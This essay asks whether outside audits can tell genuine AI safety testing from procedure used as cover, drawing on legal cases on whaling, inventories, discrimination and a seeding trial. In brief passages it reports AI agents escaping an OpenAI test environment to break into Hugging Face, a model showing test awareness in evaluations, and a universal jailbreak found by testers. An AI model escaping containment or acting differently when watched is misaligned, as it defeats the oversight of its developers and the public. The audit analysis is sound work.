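# Whether third-party audits can tell genuine AI safety testing from routine procedure used as cover

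## What a safety audit of an AI developer is

In a safety audit of an AI developer, an outside organisation with access to confidential information checks whether the company's claims about safety are true and whether its practices meet a relevant standard. "Developer" here means a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, that trains frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) develops the idea in detail, drawing on financial auditing, aviation and food safety. It also notes that full auditing of this kind did not yet exist at the end of 2025. There was only a young field of narrower outside assessments, mostly of single models.

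Developers already test their models for dangerous abilities. They follow written procedures, publish some of the results, and cite both as proof that they take safety seriously. This is hard for an auditor to confirm because a company can keep up a testing procedure for the sake of safety or appearances, and the paperwork may look much the same either way.

In July 2026, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own, using software tools) escaped from a test environment at OpenAI and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In September, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to give outside evaluators access close to an employee's, an arrangement called embedded assessment. In November, OpenAI named the first four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Illinois's SB 315 requires large developers to hire a third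 party every year for an independent audit of compliance (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*).

### The testing routine

A hypothetical developer runs the same set of tests on every model it trains to measure how much the model could help someone make a biological weapon. Company policy sets a threshold score in advance, and a model that scores above it should not be released until the company has added safeguards. Each release also needs signed approval. Together, these documented safety tests, thresholds and sign-offs are the developer's testing routine.

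Real routines are larger but have the same basic structure. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from an industry body whose members are frontier developers, describes two stages. In the first, the developer's own staff test what a model can do. If the model crosses a threshold, staff move to the second stage, in which they add protections, test whether those work, and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

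A capability test is usually a set of questions or tasks with a scoring method. The better ones start from how harm would happen. For biological weapons, experts might identify the laboratory steps where an attacker would most likely get stuck, and the testers then write questions about those steps. A quiz on general microbiology is easier to write, but a model could do well on it and still be of little use to an attacker. Developers run many tests automatically and bring in specialists for deeper checks. Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* reports that much of this work still took place inside the companies in November 2026.

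The score depends heavily on elicitation, the effort testers make to draw out everything a model can do. Testers run the model inside software called a harness, which gives it tools, keeps track of earlier steps and lets it retry after a mistake. They also decide how much computing it may use on a task. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) reports that when the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, raised the limit for simulated cyberattacks from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the small units of text that a model processes), performance improved by up to 59 percent. Performance was still rising at the top of that range, so a score from such a test is a lower bound on ability.

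Refusals also distort scores, because a model that declines a dangerous question gets no credit even if it could have answered. Models may also recognise that they are being tested. Apollo Research, an evaluation organisation, put GPT-5.5 in a situation where high scores might block its deployment. The model still answered correctly, but its reasoning showed signs of test awareness in 52 percent of the samples, so the reassuring result deserves some caution. A low score on the invented developer's biology battery indicates low ability only if the testers tried hard to get a high one.

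A threshold is a test result, fixed in advance, that should trigger a safeguard, a delay or a halt. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines two thresholds. "High" capability could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, and "Critical" capability could introduce unprecedented new ones. The policy rules out deploying a model at High until the company has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks, and at Critical it also requires safeguards during development. According to the technology news site The Decoder, the policy tracks areas including biological and chemical applications, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* placed a model called Astra at the Critical level for cybersecurity, the first OpenAI model to reach that level, and said that it required stronger safeguards.

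Safeguards include training a model to refuse, filtering its inputs and outputs, flagging suspicious use, and limiting who gets access. They need separate tests by people who try to defeat them. Testers at the UK institute found a "universal jailbreak" for GPT-5.5, a single attack pattern that got past its safeguards across the malicious cyber queries OpenAI had supplied. According to OpenAI, the testers then built a custom harness to apply the pattern repeatedly, which made the attack stronger.

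Someone then has to decide whether the risks are "sufficiently" small, a word that leaves much to judgement. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group made up of the company's own leaders recommends what safeguards a model needs. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute describes a cycle of testing and fixes that can inform the decision to release. The rules also change. In August, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company was revising its framework.

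The last part of the routine is the system card, a public report that accompanies a new model and often summarises its test results. It is the only part most outsiders see. Brundage and colleagues found that system cards often omit details about methods and sometimes mention outside evaluators without naming them.

### Evaluating a model and auditing a company

OpenAI uses "evaluation" to mean a particular test or measurement. An assessment is a broader judgement about whether the evidence supports a claim, and it may draw on documents and interviews as well as test scores. An audit is a demanding kind of assessment. Brundage and colleagues describe it as a systematic process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims to give assurance that the claims are accurate or that the organisation meets the applicable standards.

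Most outside work so far has consisted of evaluations. In June 2026, for example, the nonprofit evaluator METR (2026) reported on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI gave METR remote access to the final model, a "railfree" version without the usual restrictions, and the model's raw reasoning. It also provided a guide to the test software and updated answers to a questionnaire about risk. OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the report before publication. Apart from the questionnaire answers, this evidence is about the model, so it can't show whether the company's monitors cover every place where staff use that model, or what happens when a monitor raises an alarm.

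Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that many risks depend on the procedures and controls around a model as much as on the model itself. A model can also do harm inside the company before it is released, or even if it never is. Brundage and colleagues call it an "abstraction error" to examine one component in isolation and draw conclusions about the whole organisation.

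In the invented case, an evaluator would ask how much dangerous biology the model can do. An auditor would also ask whether the test battery ran on the version the company released, who chose the threshold, what happened the last time a score came near it, and who can waive the rule.

Confidence in an audit's answers should depend on how much access the auditors had and what work they did. Brundage and colleagues grade this in four assurance levels. At the lower levels, auditors rely largely on information from the company. At higher levels, they assume less and check more for themselves, but only auditors at the highest level can rule out serious deception by the company. Those at lower levels may still discover deception or find good evidence against it. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered the lowest level the peak of current practice and the top two not yet feasible.

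### What outside assessors do

The Frontier Model Forum describes three functions of outside assessment: confirmation, robustness and supplementation. A developer can combine them. The Forum says targeted confirmation may be enough for a model far below any threshold, and it suggests adding robustness work for a model near or above one.

Confirmation means checking the developer's own tests. The most direct way is to rerun them with the same prompts and scoring, usually focusing on results that are surprising or close to a threshold. A rerun can expose programming errors, biased scoring, or a score that shifts when someone rewords a prompt slightly. The auditor needs a nearly identical version of the model and full documentation of the original test, which the Frontier Model Forum admits is often difficult.

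Assessors can also review the method without rerunning anything. They might ask whether the invented developer's battery measures the ability to make a weapon or only familiarity with a textbook, and whether it is too easy or too hard to give a useful warning. This review won't catch mistakes made while running the test. A third approach is to read the developer's whole argument, from the test results through the assumptions to the decision to release, and look for weak steps, such as treating absence of evidence as evidence of absence. The Frontier Model Forum concedes a limit here that matters a great deal for audits, which is that documents record the intended design and actual operation may differ.

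Robustness means examining a safety claim by methods other than the developer's. For GPT-5, OpenAI arranged for outside teams to use their own methods to study long-running autonomy, deception, the planning of laboratory work and offensive hacking. Robustness also includes adversarial testing, in which testers attack a model's safeguards as a criminal might. Assessors of the invented developer could set the battery aside, write their own practical laboratory problems, and give the model a better harness for solving them. The developer's claim would be stronger if the two sets of results agreed, while a much higher score on the new problems would suggest that the battery misses something.

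This kind of work requires scarce experts and enough time, which auditors often lack. NPR reports that SecureBio, a nonprofit that evaluates models' biological capabilities, had four business days with Astra before its public release. Under the standard SecureBio follows, an independent evaluation often needs at least twenty. If a brief evaluation finds no problems, that is weak evidence that none exist.

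Supplementation means giving the developer expertise or capacity that it lacks. For example, a biosecurity specialist might design the test battery. The Frontier Model Forum treats supplementation as building an assessment more than checking a safety claim. The distinction matters for audits because someone who helped write a test is poorly placed to certify it.

### Two developers with the same file

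Two companies could adopt the invented routine for different reasons and still file identical documents: a description of the tests, a table of scores below the threshold, a signed approval and a system card. The first company wants to know whether its models are dangerous. Its biologists chose the questions carefully, its testers work hard to push the score up, and its managers would hold back a release if a model crossed the threshold. The second company wants something to show regulators and customers. It picked the tests because its models do badly on them, its testers stop at the first low score, and its managers would find a reason to raise the threshold if a model crossed it.

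Confirming test results does not easily separate a company that tests sincerely from one that uses testing as cover. Rerunning the tests reproduces both companies' low scores. A review of the method might reveal that a test battery covers only textbook knowledge, but a sincere company can make that mistake, and a cynical one can buy a respectable test. Robustness work goes further, because a different test with stronger elicitation may reveal an ability that the battery missed. That would show that the battery is a poor measure, but not why the company uses it. If the current model is too weak to be dangerous, both companies may pass every honest test an outsider can devise. The difference between them would show only when there was a stronger model and one of them had to delay its release.

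Ineffective testing and testing done in bad faith are separate problems. A testing routine is ineffective if it doesn't reduce risk, whether or not anyone means to deceive. A pretext is a stated purpose that hides the real one, and a company that maintains a testing routine on a pretext is using it as cover. An auditor who approves an ineffective or pretextual routine makes a false acceptance.

False acceptances would also affect competition between developers. Brundage and colleagues point out that responsible developers spend more on safety, while less cautious ones can make similar claims at lower cost. They expect audits to help by making the quality of safety work easier for buyers to observe. Audits can do this only if they distinguish the two kinds of developer; otherwise, less cautious developers would get the same certificate for less effort.

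## Purpose, motive and effect of a safety test

The two developers with identical files differ in why they test, which can refer to either purpose or motive. The purpose of a procedure is the aim that its design and use actually serve. The motive is the reason the people in charge keep it going. Suppose the invented developer's only motive for setting up its biology battery was that a large customer asked for one. The battery's purpose would still be to find dangerous models if specialists wrote hard questions, testers pushed for high scores and managers held back any model that crossed the threshold.

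The effect of a safety test is how much it lowers the risk of harm. A test with the right purpose can still miss most of the models it is meant to find. Auditors can measure effect at least partly by testing the same model with better methods. They can look for evidence of purpose in the choice of questions and in what managers did with the results. Motive is harder to determine because auditors can't observe what people think, and people in the same company may have different motives.

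Here, a routine is sincere if the people in charge keep it up because they want to find and reduce danger, and insincere if they keep it up mainly for another reason, such as sales, reputation or legal protection. Either kind may or may not work.

### Sincere or not, effective or not

A sincere and effective testing routine can be hard to verify if none of the developer's models has yet been strong enough to cross the threshold. Suppose the developer has tested ten models and released all ten. Its managers would have delayed a release if a model had crossed the threshold, but the record would look the same if someone had signed the forms without reading them. An auditor who requires a delayed release as proof of good faith would reject this routine, even though it deserves approval.

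Testers who care just as much might give the model its biology questions without tools or repeated attempts, because that is how they tested earlier models. They would get a low score and believe it. Interviews, emails and meeting notes would all support their sincerity, so an auditor looking for bad faith would find none and might approve a routine that doesn't work. People can also soften a test without deciding to. Apollo Research's *Theories of Change for AI Auditing* (2023) warns that auditors inside a company may show "anticipatory obedience", or go easy so that colleagues don't see them as slowing the work down.

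Safety testing can be effective even when the managers behind it are insincere. Managers might think that talk of AI-designed weapons is nonsense but want a government contract. They hire the best biosecurity testers they can find and publicly promise to hold back any model above the risk threshold. When a model crosses it, they keep the promise because they would otherwise lose the contract. The tests' stated purpose is not a pretext, because their design and use serve safety, but the managers' professed concern is false. The protection therefore lasts only as long as the contract is worth more to them than releasing the model.

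When people imagine testing used as cover, they usually picture an insincere routine that achieves nothing, and a careful manager can hide the insincerity almost completely. She never orders a false result, but she sets a small computing budget, keeps an old set of questions, and schedules the tests for the week before launch. She can justify these choices as ways to save money, keep scores comparable, and test the final version. The testers below her work in good faith within those limits and would answer an auditor honestly, but only she knows that she chose the limits to keep the score down.

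Motives may also be mixed. A chief executive may fear a catastrophe and also want to reassure investors, while a company lawyer thinks only about liability. As long as all these aims call for the same test, it is more useful to ask what happens when they diverge than to ask which one is real. They might diverge, for instance, when a stronger test would delay the launch and no outsider would notice its absence. The same company's sincerity can vary from test to test, depending on how much time or money the test takes.

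A safety test can lose its purpose without anyone changing their mind about safety. Suppose scientists built a battery of tests three model generations ago, when a high score would have alarmed them. Those scientists have since left, and the newest models can operate laboratory software, which the battery doesn't cover. Staff still run the battery because the release form has a box for the score. It now serves mainly to complete the form, even though everyone involved would say, and believe, that they test for safety.

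### Pretext and its neighbours

A pretext requires someone who knows that the stated purpose is not the real one. A routine that has become a habit has no such person, and is better described by what sociologists call decoupling. *Institutionalized Organizations* (Meyer and Rowan, 1977) describes how organisations adopt offices, programmes and procedures partly because society expects any proper organisation to have them. Having them brings legitimacy and resources and helps ward off claims of negligence, whether or not the work improves. Decoupling occurs when the official procedures get in the way of the practical work and the organisation keeps both by loosening the link between them.

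In a decoupled organisation, goals become vague and data about results disappear. Meyer and Rowan give the example of hospitals, which treat patients rather than cure them. An AI developer would be doing something similar if it reported that every model "underwent testing" and never asked how many dangerous models the tests would catch. People overlook anomalies and assume that their colleagues are doing their jobs properly. Meyer and Rowan say that the resulting confidence is "in no way fraudulent". Committed staff may make things work informally, outside the official structure, so a developer's real safety work could be better than its paperwork suggests.

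Meyer and Rowan also observed that outsiders such as accrediting agencies and boards of trustees tend to take credentials at face value, because doing so is more stable than inspecting. They expected decoupling where output is hard to appraise, as in schools and research and development units. Safety work is also hard to appraise, since its product is harm that doesn't happen. Their article illustrates a theory but does not measure how common decoupling is. The theory predicts that organisations in one industry will look alike on paper and differ in practice, which makes the two developers with the same file less surprising. A later review, *Isomorphism, Diffusion and Decoupling*, reports that expectations about how organisations should look become more entrenched as more organisations conform to them. A new AI company might therefore adopt a testing routine simply because every serious developer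 has one, without much concern about danger or any wish to deceive.

Inspections can also become empty procedure. Power (1999), in *The Audit Society: Rituals of Verification*, argued that what people demand of audits fits poorly with what audits can do. Organisations formalise their work to make it auditable, and this can have harmful side effects. A developer might, for example, replace an expert's open-ended probing of a model with a fixed multiple-choice test because an auditor can check a score more easily. The test would get worse even if both sides were sincere. Power (2024), in *Twenty-five years of the audit society*, takes up critics' complaints that the original book relied too much on Britain, didn't explain the underlying mechanism, and tended to choose cases where the effect had already appeared. Cases chosen that way can illustrate the problem but can't show how often it occurs.

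Cosmetic compliance comes closest to pretext. American law in many fields reduces or removes a company's liability if it can show an "effective" internal compliance programme. Krawiec's *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance* (2003) argues that the outward signs of such a programme are "easily mimicked", while courts and regulators find it hard to determine whether it works. A company can then continue profitable misconduct and still get the legal benefit. Krawiec gives two reasons why a company might choose a programme that doesn't work. Breaking the law may be profitable because penalties are too low or detection is imperfect. Managers may also gain from misconduct while the losses fall mostly on others.

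Krawiec thinks most managers are probably committed to preventing violations. She points out that even committed companies buy costly and possibly useless extra procedures, because the law punishes companies that lack them. So "cosmetic" describes a programme's effect on a company's appearance, and only some cosmetic programmes are pretexts. An AI developer that adds a sixth test battery because its competitors have six may be spending money on appearances without hiding anything.

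An audit can itself serve as cover. Ellen Goodman and Julia Trehu used the term "audit-washing" for weak audits of algorithms that give false assurance, so that a company gets credit for accountability without having done the work. The outsider's approval misleads the public, whether or not the company's own routine is a pretext. ICLR Blogposts' *Fairness Audits as Theater* makes a similar charge against audits that check AI systems for bias, calling them "legitimation theater" and tracing the failure to structural problems. Audit-washing therefore need not involve a corrupt auditor, since a narrow task and a certificate that claims more than the audit checked could be enough.

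*Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024) uses the word in its title more narrowly than some people do, to mean presenting gains in general ability as gains in safety. Ren and colleagues combined results from twelve ability tests into a single capability score for each of 26 chat models, then checked how closely the models' ranking on various safety benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) followed their ranking on that score. They counted a correlation under 40 percent as low, and the correlation for MT-Bench, which tests how well a model's conversation suits human preferences, was 78.7 percent. A company could raise its MT-Bench score simply by training a larger model and then announce progress on alignment, meaning how well a model follows people's goals.

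Safetywashing doesn't require a deceiver either, since the company might believe its announcement. A high correlation isn't a fault in every test. The biology battery is meant to register dangerous ability, so its scores should rise as models become more capable. Ren and colleagues also caution that a low correlation doesn't make a benchmark good. Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2025) use "safetywashing" more loosely. In *The necessity of AI audit standards boards*, they say that a company's auditing of itself "easily becomes safety-washing", a sense closer to cosmetic compliance.

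### When a test result can change a decision

An auditor can put off most of these classification questions by asking what the developer would do with a bad result. A test is decision-sensitive if some result it could plausibly give would change what the developer does. Decision theory measures this with the value of information, which is how much a result lowers the expected loss from a decision, compared with the best decision one could make without it. Expected loss is the average loss over all possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

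Suppose that 2 percent of the invented developer's models are dangerous. Releasing a dangerous model causes a loss of 100 units, and holding back any model, dangerous or safe, causes a loss of 5. Without a test, the average loss per model is 2 (2 percent of 100) if the developer releases every model and 5 if it holds them all back, so it does better to release them all.

Out of 1,000 models, 20 are dangerous and 980 are safe. A test that catches 80 percent of the dangerous models and wrongly flags 10 percent of the safe ones would flag 16 dangerous models and 98 safe ones. Holding these 114 models would cause a loss of 570, and releasing the 4 dangerous models it missed would cause a loss of 400. The total loss is 970, or 0.97 per model, so the test is worth 1.03 per model, less the cost of running it.

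Holding a flagged model is the better choice even though most flagged models are safe. About 14 percent are dangerous, so releasing one leads to an average loss of 14 units, compared with 5 for holding it. Even with this good test and a developer who acts on its results, there is about a 30 percent chance that ten models in a row will raise no flag, so a clean run of that length is weak evidence that the routine is a formality.

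If the developer releases every model whatever the result, its expected loss goes back to 2 and the test is worth nothing. This is true even if the questions are excellent, the scores are reported honestly, and the managers sincerely find a reason to dismiss each alarm. If they heed half the alarms, chosen at random, the test keeps half its value.

Weak elicitation can make a test just as worthless. Suppose the testers make so little effort that the test catches only 10 percent of dangerous models and still flags 10 percent of safe ones. It now flags 2 of the 20 dangerous models and 98 of the 980 safe ones. Of the 100 flagged models, 2 percent are dangerous, the same share as before the test. A flag therefore provides no information, and the best response is to ignore it. A developer that held the flagged models would lose 500 from holding them and 1,800 from the 18 dangerous ones it missed,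 or 2.3 per model tested, which is worse than not testing.

A test can do harm if it changes decisions for no good reason. If the false-alarm rate is 10 percent, the test must catch about 26 percent of dangerous models to be worth acting on. Weak elicitation would probably reduce false alarms as well as detections, since it lowers scores in general. If the false-alarm rate fell to 1 percent, even the test that catches 10 percent of dangerous models would have some value, though only about 0.14 per model. An auditor needs to know both the detection rate and the false-alarm rate, which a table of scores below a threshold doesn't provide.

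These figures count harm to everyone. A developer might count only the harm that falls on itself, through lawsuits or lost customers. If that is 20 of the 100 units, the developer loses 2.8 units on average by releasing a flagged model and 5 by holding it, so it will release the model. The break-even point is about 36 units, and a developer that counts less than that will ignore every flag from the good test. The managers' motive, meaning whose losses they care about, can therefore determine whether an accurate test has any effect.

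The model is crude. It assumes a developer can only release or hold, while real developers can also add safeguards or limit who gets access, and nobody knows the true share of AI models that are dangerous. But it shows what an auditor has to find out: how much the test detects, how often it raises false alarms, and what the developer does next.

### Does motive matter if the test works?

One could conclude that auditors should forget about motive and study detection and response. Set out in steps, the argument runs as follows.

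1. The point of auditing a testing routine is to lower the chance that a dangerous model causes harm.
2. A routine lowers that chance only through what its tests detect and what the developer does about the results.
3. If two developers' tests detect the same things, and both developers respond in the same way, their routines lower the chance equally, whatever their motives.
4. An auditor who has established detection and response therefore has no need to know the motive.

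If an audit aims to prevent harm, it has to put a safety test's effect before the company's motive. The expected cost of 0.97 is the same whether the company fears a catastrophe or wants a contract. An auditor who demanded pure motives would reject the company that wants a contract, even though its tests work, and might be too lenient with sincere testers who forgot to give their model any tools. Motive could still matter, since a certificate also helps the public decide whom to trust, and people may reasonably want to know whether a company means what it says about itself.

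It is difficult for auditors to establish how a developer responds to test results. They can examine its responses to past results, but they want to rely on its responses to future ones, including results worse than any so far. They also see only some of what the developer does, and its motive predicts how it acts where they don't look. Suppose auditors examine half of all releases, and the developer knows which half and acts on flags only there. The expected loss per model is 0.97 in the audited half and 2 in the other, so the true average is about 1.49. A sincere developer would act the same way in both halves.

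Defenders of the argument can reply that auditors should pick decisions to examine at random after they have been made, so that the developer can't know in advance which ones will be checked. Penalties can then deter even a developer that cares nothing about harm to others. Such a developer saves 5 units each time it ignores a flag. If auditors check one decision in five and always recognise an ignored flag, any penalty above 25 units makes obeying flags the better choice for the developer. Apollo Research made a similar point without the numbers, saying that a developer that expects to be audited, and penalised if it fails, might adopt stronger safety norms and be more careful about training and releasing models. It added that auditors' recommendations need regulatory authority behind them.

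This reply is a good one for known tests and recorded decisions, because it works even on people who are insincere, as long as obeying is in their interest. But the penalty has to rise with the gain from ignoring a flag. If a rival's launch raised the developer's saving from 5 units to 20, the penalty would have to exceed 100, and the pressure to ignore a flag would be greatest when the penalty was most likely to be too small. The penalty also has to reach the person who decides. A fine on the company may not deter an executive whose bonus depends on the launch date, as in Krawiec's account of managers who gain from misconduct while others bear the losses.

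Random sampling also works only on recorded decisions. If a tester tries the model informally, sees an alarming score and starts the official run with a weaker harness, the first attempt may never enter the records that auditors sample. Rules against this help only if someone can find the missing attempt, which may depend on a colleague who thinks it matters.

Motive matters most for tests that don't exist yet. A new kind of model may pose a danger that no policy covers, and an auditor can't sample the results of a test that the developer never thought to write. A developer that wants to find dangers has a reason to look for this one before any contract mentions it, while a developer that tests only to fulfil a contract can wait.

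Auditors can learn something about a developer's motives from how it works and what its employees say. Manheim and colleagues want them to audit the development process and safety culture as well as the finished model, and point out that American aviation regulators already ask employees how they see safety culture and how important safety is to their work. A similar survey at an AI developer could show whether a tester who asks for another week usually gets it. It can't reveal what a chief executive privately wants, and the answers may be out of date after a change of management or a bad quarter.

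## How courts and regulators decide whether a stated purpose is genuine

Courts and regulators often have to decide whether an organisation is acting for the reason it gives. Like auditors, they can't observe motives directly, so they need tests based on available evidence. They use tests of objective fit to compare what the organisation does with its stated aim, and tests of subjective motive to look for the real reason behind a decision. Cases from whaling, policing, employment, medicine and corporate crime show how both kinds of test work.

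### Research whaling in the Antarctic

In 1982, the International Whaling Commission adopted a moratorium on commercial whaling, but the treaty it works under still let governments issue permits to kill whales "for purposes of scientific research". Japan started a research programme called JARPA in the first season after the moratorium applied to it, and its ships killed more than 6,700 Antarctic minke whales over 18 years. A second programme, JARPA II, followed in 2005. Australia took Japan to court in 2010, arguing that the research was cover for commercial whaling.

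In *Whaling in the Antarctic* (2014), the International Court of Justice accepted that Japan's whaling programme, JARPA II, broadly involved scientific research, since it had research questions and its staff collected and analysed data systematically. To decide whether the killing was "for purposes of" that research, the court asked whether the programme's design and implementation were reasonable in relation to its stated aims. The court expected Japan to explain the objective basis for its decisions, but didn't judge whether the aims were important or whether the programme was the best way to pursue them.

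The judges left motive aside, reasoning that states often pursue several goals at once, so a programme could qualify even if some officials had motives beyond science. But those motives couldn't justify killing more whales than the research reasonably required. For example, Japan could sell the meat and spend the proceeds on research, but it couldn't kill extra whales to raise money.

Under JARPA II, Japan planned to take about 850 minke whales a season, roughly twice the target of the earlier programme, JARPA, plus 50 fin whales and 50 humpbacks. Japan said it needed more whales because it now wanted to study the whole ecosystem and model competition between species. The judges found that the two programmes' aims and methods overlapped considerably. Japan had also launched JARPA II before the commission's scientific committee had finished reviewing JARPA.

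The number of whales needed depended heavily on statistical choices. One aim was to detect changes in the share of mature female minke whales that were pregnant. The researchers calculated that detecting a 1.5 percent rate of decline from a starting share of 90 percent would take 663 whales a year over six years, but only 87 a year over twelve. They chose six years for minke whales and twelve for the other two species, although they wanted to model competition among all three. Japan's own expert witness called the six-year period "arbitrary". The judges thought six years could be reasonable but found Japan's reasons for it inconsistent. They also noted that the plan's poorly explained choices kept leading to a total of about 850, which supported Australia's claim that Japan had chosen the total first and worked backwards.

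The targets for the larger whales were too low. Japan's researchers had calculated that they needed at least 131 whales of each species a year to detect a particular change in the age of sexual maturity, but the plan called for 50. The judges could see the problem by comparing the plan with the calculations behind it, without needing their own theory of whale biology.

They also compared the plan with what happened at sea.

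| Species | Planned catch per season | Actual catch |
|---|---|---|
| Antarctic minke whale | 850, plus or minus 10 percent | 853 in the first season, about 450 a season on average, 103 in 2012–13 |
| Fin whale | 50, after a two-year trial with a target of 10 | 18 in total over the first seven seasons |
| Humpback whale | 50, after a two-year trial with a target of zero | None |

Japan blamed the shortfall in minke whales on a ship fire and sabotage by anti-whaling activists. The judges thought sabotage might have contributed, but the catch had already fallen to 505 and 551 in the two seasons before the incidents Japan cited. Japan had also given up humpbacks at the request of the commission's chair, and its main ship couldn't haul larger fin whales aboard, yet it never changed the programme's aims or targets. It argued that smaller catches could still produce useful results if the research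 ran longer or accepted less accuracy. This argument made the target of 850 minke whales harder to defend, since Japan was now saying that the research could succeed with fewer.

By then JARPA II had killed about 3,600 minke whales. Japan could point to only two peer-reviewed papers, which used data from seven and two whales and did not relate to the programme's aims. Japan objected that it was too early to assess the results because the first periodic review hadn't taken place. The judges agreed that most results could be expected only after the planned research periods, but they found the output limited given that the first six-year phase was already over.

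The International Court of Justice ruled by twelve votes to four that Japan's permits for its JARPA II whaling programme were not for purposes of scientific research, and ordered Japan to revoke them. It ruled this way even though it also found, by thirteen votes to three, that Japan had met its duty to submit the research plan for review with all the required information. The court didn't decide whether JARPA II was commercial whaling.

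Motive played a small part in the reasoning. Japan had argued that commercial whalers take only valuable species, while researchers also take less valuable ones. The judges noted that JARPA II took almost only minke whales, and quoted a Japanese official who praised the taste of the meat and said the programme was necessary for a stable supply. They used his words to reject Japan's argument about how the programme worked. A statement about motive can therefore help show whether a programme fits its stated purpose, even when motive doesn't decide the case.

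### Police inventories and the limits on discretion

American police usually need a warrant to search someone's belongings, but they don't need one to list the contents of an impounded car. The exception exists because the list is supposed to protect the owner's property, protect the police from false claims of theft, and reveal anything dangerous. Police could easily use it as cover for a drug search.

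In February 1984, police in Boulder, Colorado, arrested Steven Bertine for drunk driving. An officer inventoried his van before it was towed, opened a closed backpack, and found cocaine, other drugs and cash. In *Colorado v. Bertine* (1987), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled seven to two that prosecutors could use this evidence because the police had followed standard procedures, which required officers to open containers, and nobody had shown that they acted in bad faith or solely to investigate a crime. Justice Harry Blackmun wrote that standard procedures matter because officers who can't decide how far to search can't use an inventory as a general means of finding evidence.

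Justice Thurgood Marshall dissented, partly because he doubted that the procedure limited officers' discretion. The officer had testified that it was his own decision to impound the van rather than lock it in a public car park. Another officer said that the items to inventory would depend on what aroused an officer's suspicion. The majority replied that the department's rules did restrict when officers could choose the car park.

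The inventory was also poor. In the relevant part of the form, the officer did not list $150 from Bertine's wallet or $210 from a sealed envelope, and the form never mentioned Bertine's credit cards. A list with such gaps does little to protect the owner or the police. Judges applying the whaling test would probably have given the gaps more weight, because they suggest that the search did not serve its stated purpose.

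In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Florida v. Wells* (1990), a state trooper arrested a man for drunk driving and had staff at the impound lot force open a locked suitcase from the car. They found marijuana inside. All nine justices agreed that prosecutors could not use it, because the Florida Highway Patrol had no policy on opening closed containers. Chief Justice William Rehnquist wrote that an inventory must not be a "ruse for a general rummaging". Five justices added that a policy may leave officers some judgement if that judgement relates to the purpose of an inventory, for example by letting them open containers whose contents they can't determine from the outside.

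There was plenty of evidence about the trooper's motive. According to Justice William Brennan, a man who helped with the search testified that the trooper expected to find drugs because there had been a large amount of cash on the floor of the car. The two men spent ten minutes prying at the lock with knives, and the state never produced an inventory sheet. The majority didn't need this evidence because the lack of a policy was enough to decide the case.

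Motive still matters in some inventory cases. In *People v. Hauseman*, the Colorado Supreme Court read *Bertine* as calling for closer scrutiny when there is evidence of bad faith, even if officers followed the standard procedure. *Inventory Searches*, a legal overview, explains that police may not make an inventory solely to investigate, but that a legitimate inventory can remain valid if they also hope to find evidence. Mixed motives were also acceptable in the whaling case.

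A standard procedure guards against pretext by limiting what an individual with a bad motive can do. It protects much less against bad motives in the people who write the procedure. A police chief who wanted more drug arrests could order officers to open every container in every impounded car, and each officer would be following the rules in good faith.

### An employer's reason and its own practice

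In employment discrimination cases, the employer usually knows why it rejected an applicant, but the applicant does not. American courts therefore require the employer to give a reason, which the applicant can then challenge.

The aircraft maker McDonnell Douglas laid off Percy Green, a Black mechanic and civil rights activist. Green believed he was laid off because of his race, and he took part in a protest called a "stall-in". Drivers planned to block the roads and stay in their locked cars until the police arrived, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's 1973 decision in *McDonnell Douglas Corp. v. Green*. When the company later advertised for mechanics, Green applied, but the company rejected him, citing his part in the protest.

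Under the Supreme Court's procedure in *McDonnell Douglas*, an applicant must first show that he belongs to a racial minority, applied for a job he was qualified for, and was rejected while the position stayed open. These facts don't prove discrimination, but they are suspicious enough that the employer must then give a nondiscriminatory reason for the rejection. The employer doesn't have to prove that the reason is true, and later decisions confirmed that the applicant still has to persuade the court that discrimination occurred.

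The applicant then gets a chance to show that the reason is a pretext. The evidence *McDonnell Douglas* lists mostly concerns the employer's own behaviour. Green could show that the company had kept or hired white workers who took part in similar illegal protests, in which case the protest alone couldn't explain why it rejected him. He could also use evidence of how the company had treated him when he worked there, or of its general policy towards minority employees.

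The justices sent the case back to a lower court so that Green could try to prove pretext, but that court ruled for the company. The procedure gave him an explanation and a chance to challenge it, but it did not guarantee that he could find the evidence he needed.

The comparison works only if the employer treated similar cases differently. A company that had never faced another such protest would have no record to compare. If a company applied a bad rule consistently, a lawyer would find no departure from it and would need other evidence.

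### A drug trial that was also a sales campaign

Sometimes an activity fits its stated purpose well enough to look genuine from outside. The drug company Merck ran a clinical trial called ADVANTAGE with the stated aim of finding out whether patients tolerated its painkiller Vioxx better than an older drug, naproxen. The trial addressed a real medical question and enrolled real patients, and a medical journal published its results.

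Hill, Ross and colleagues (2008), in *The ADVANTAGE Seeding Trial*, examined internal company documents disclosed in lawsuits over Vioxx. They concluded that Merck's marketing division had designed and run the ADVANTAGE trial to promote the drug to doctors. Such a study is called a seeding trial because doctors who take part become familiar with a new product and may go on to prescribe it. According to the researchers, marketing staff handled both the scientific and the marketing data. The company hid the marketing purpose from the patients, the doctors who ran the trial locally, and the ethics boards that approved it.

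The ethics boards were in much the same position as an outside auditor. They could read the protocol, which set out a reasonable scientific question, but they couldn't see who had asked for the study or why. A very careful reader might have noticed warning signs, since a trial that recruits many doctors, each with only a few patients, may suit a sales campaign better than a scientific study. But large studies of common illnesses sometimes have the same design, so it would not have proved that the purpose was marketing.

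The trial also shows why a purpose can be hard to classify. Patients and doctors produced data on how people tolerated the drugs, so the scientific aim had some substance. The deception was hiding the commercial aim from people who might have refused to take part in the study, or to approve it, if they had known.

### Three questions for prosecutors

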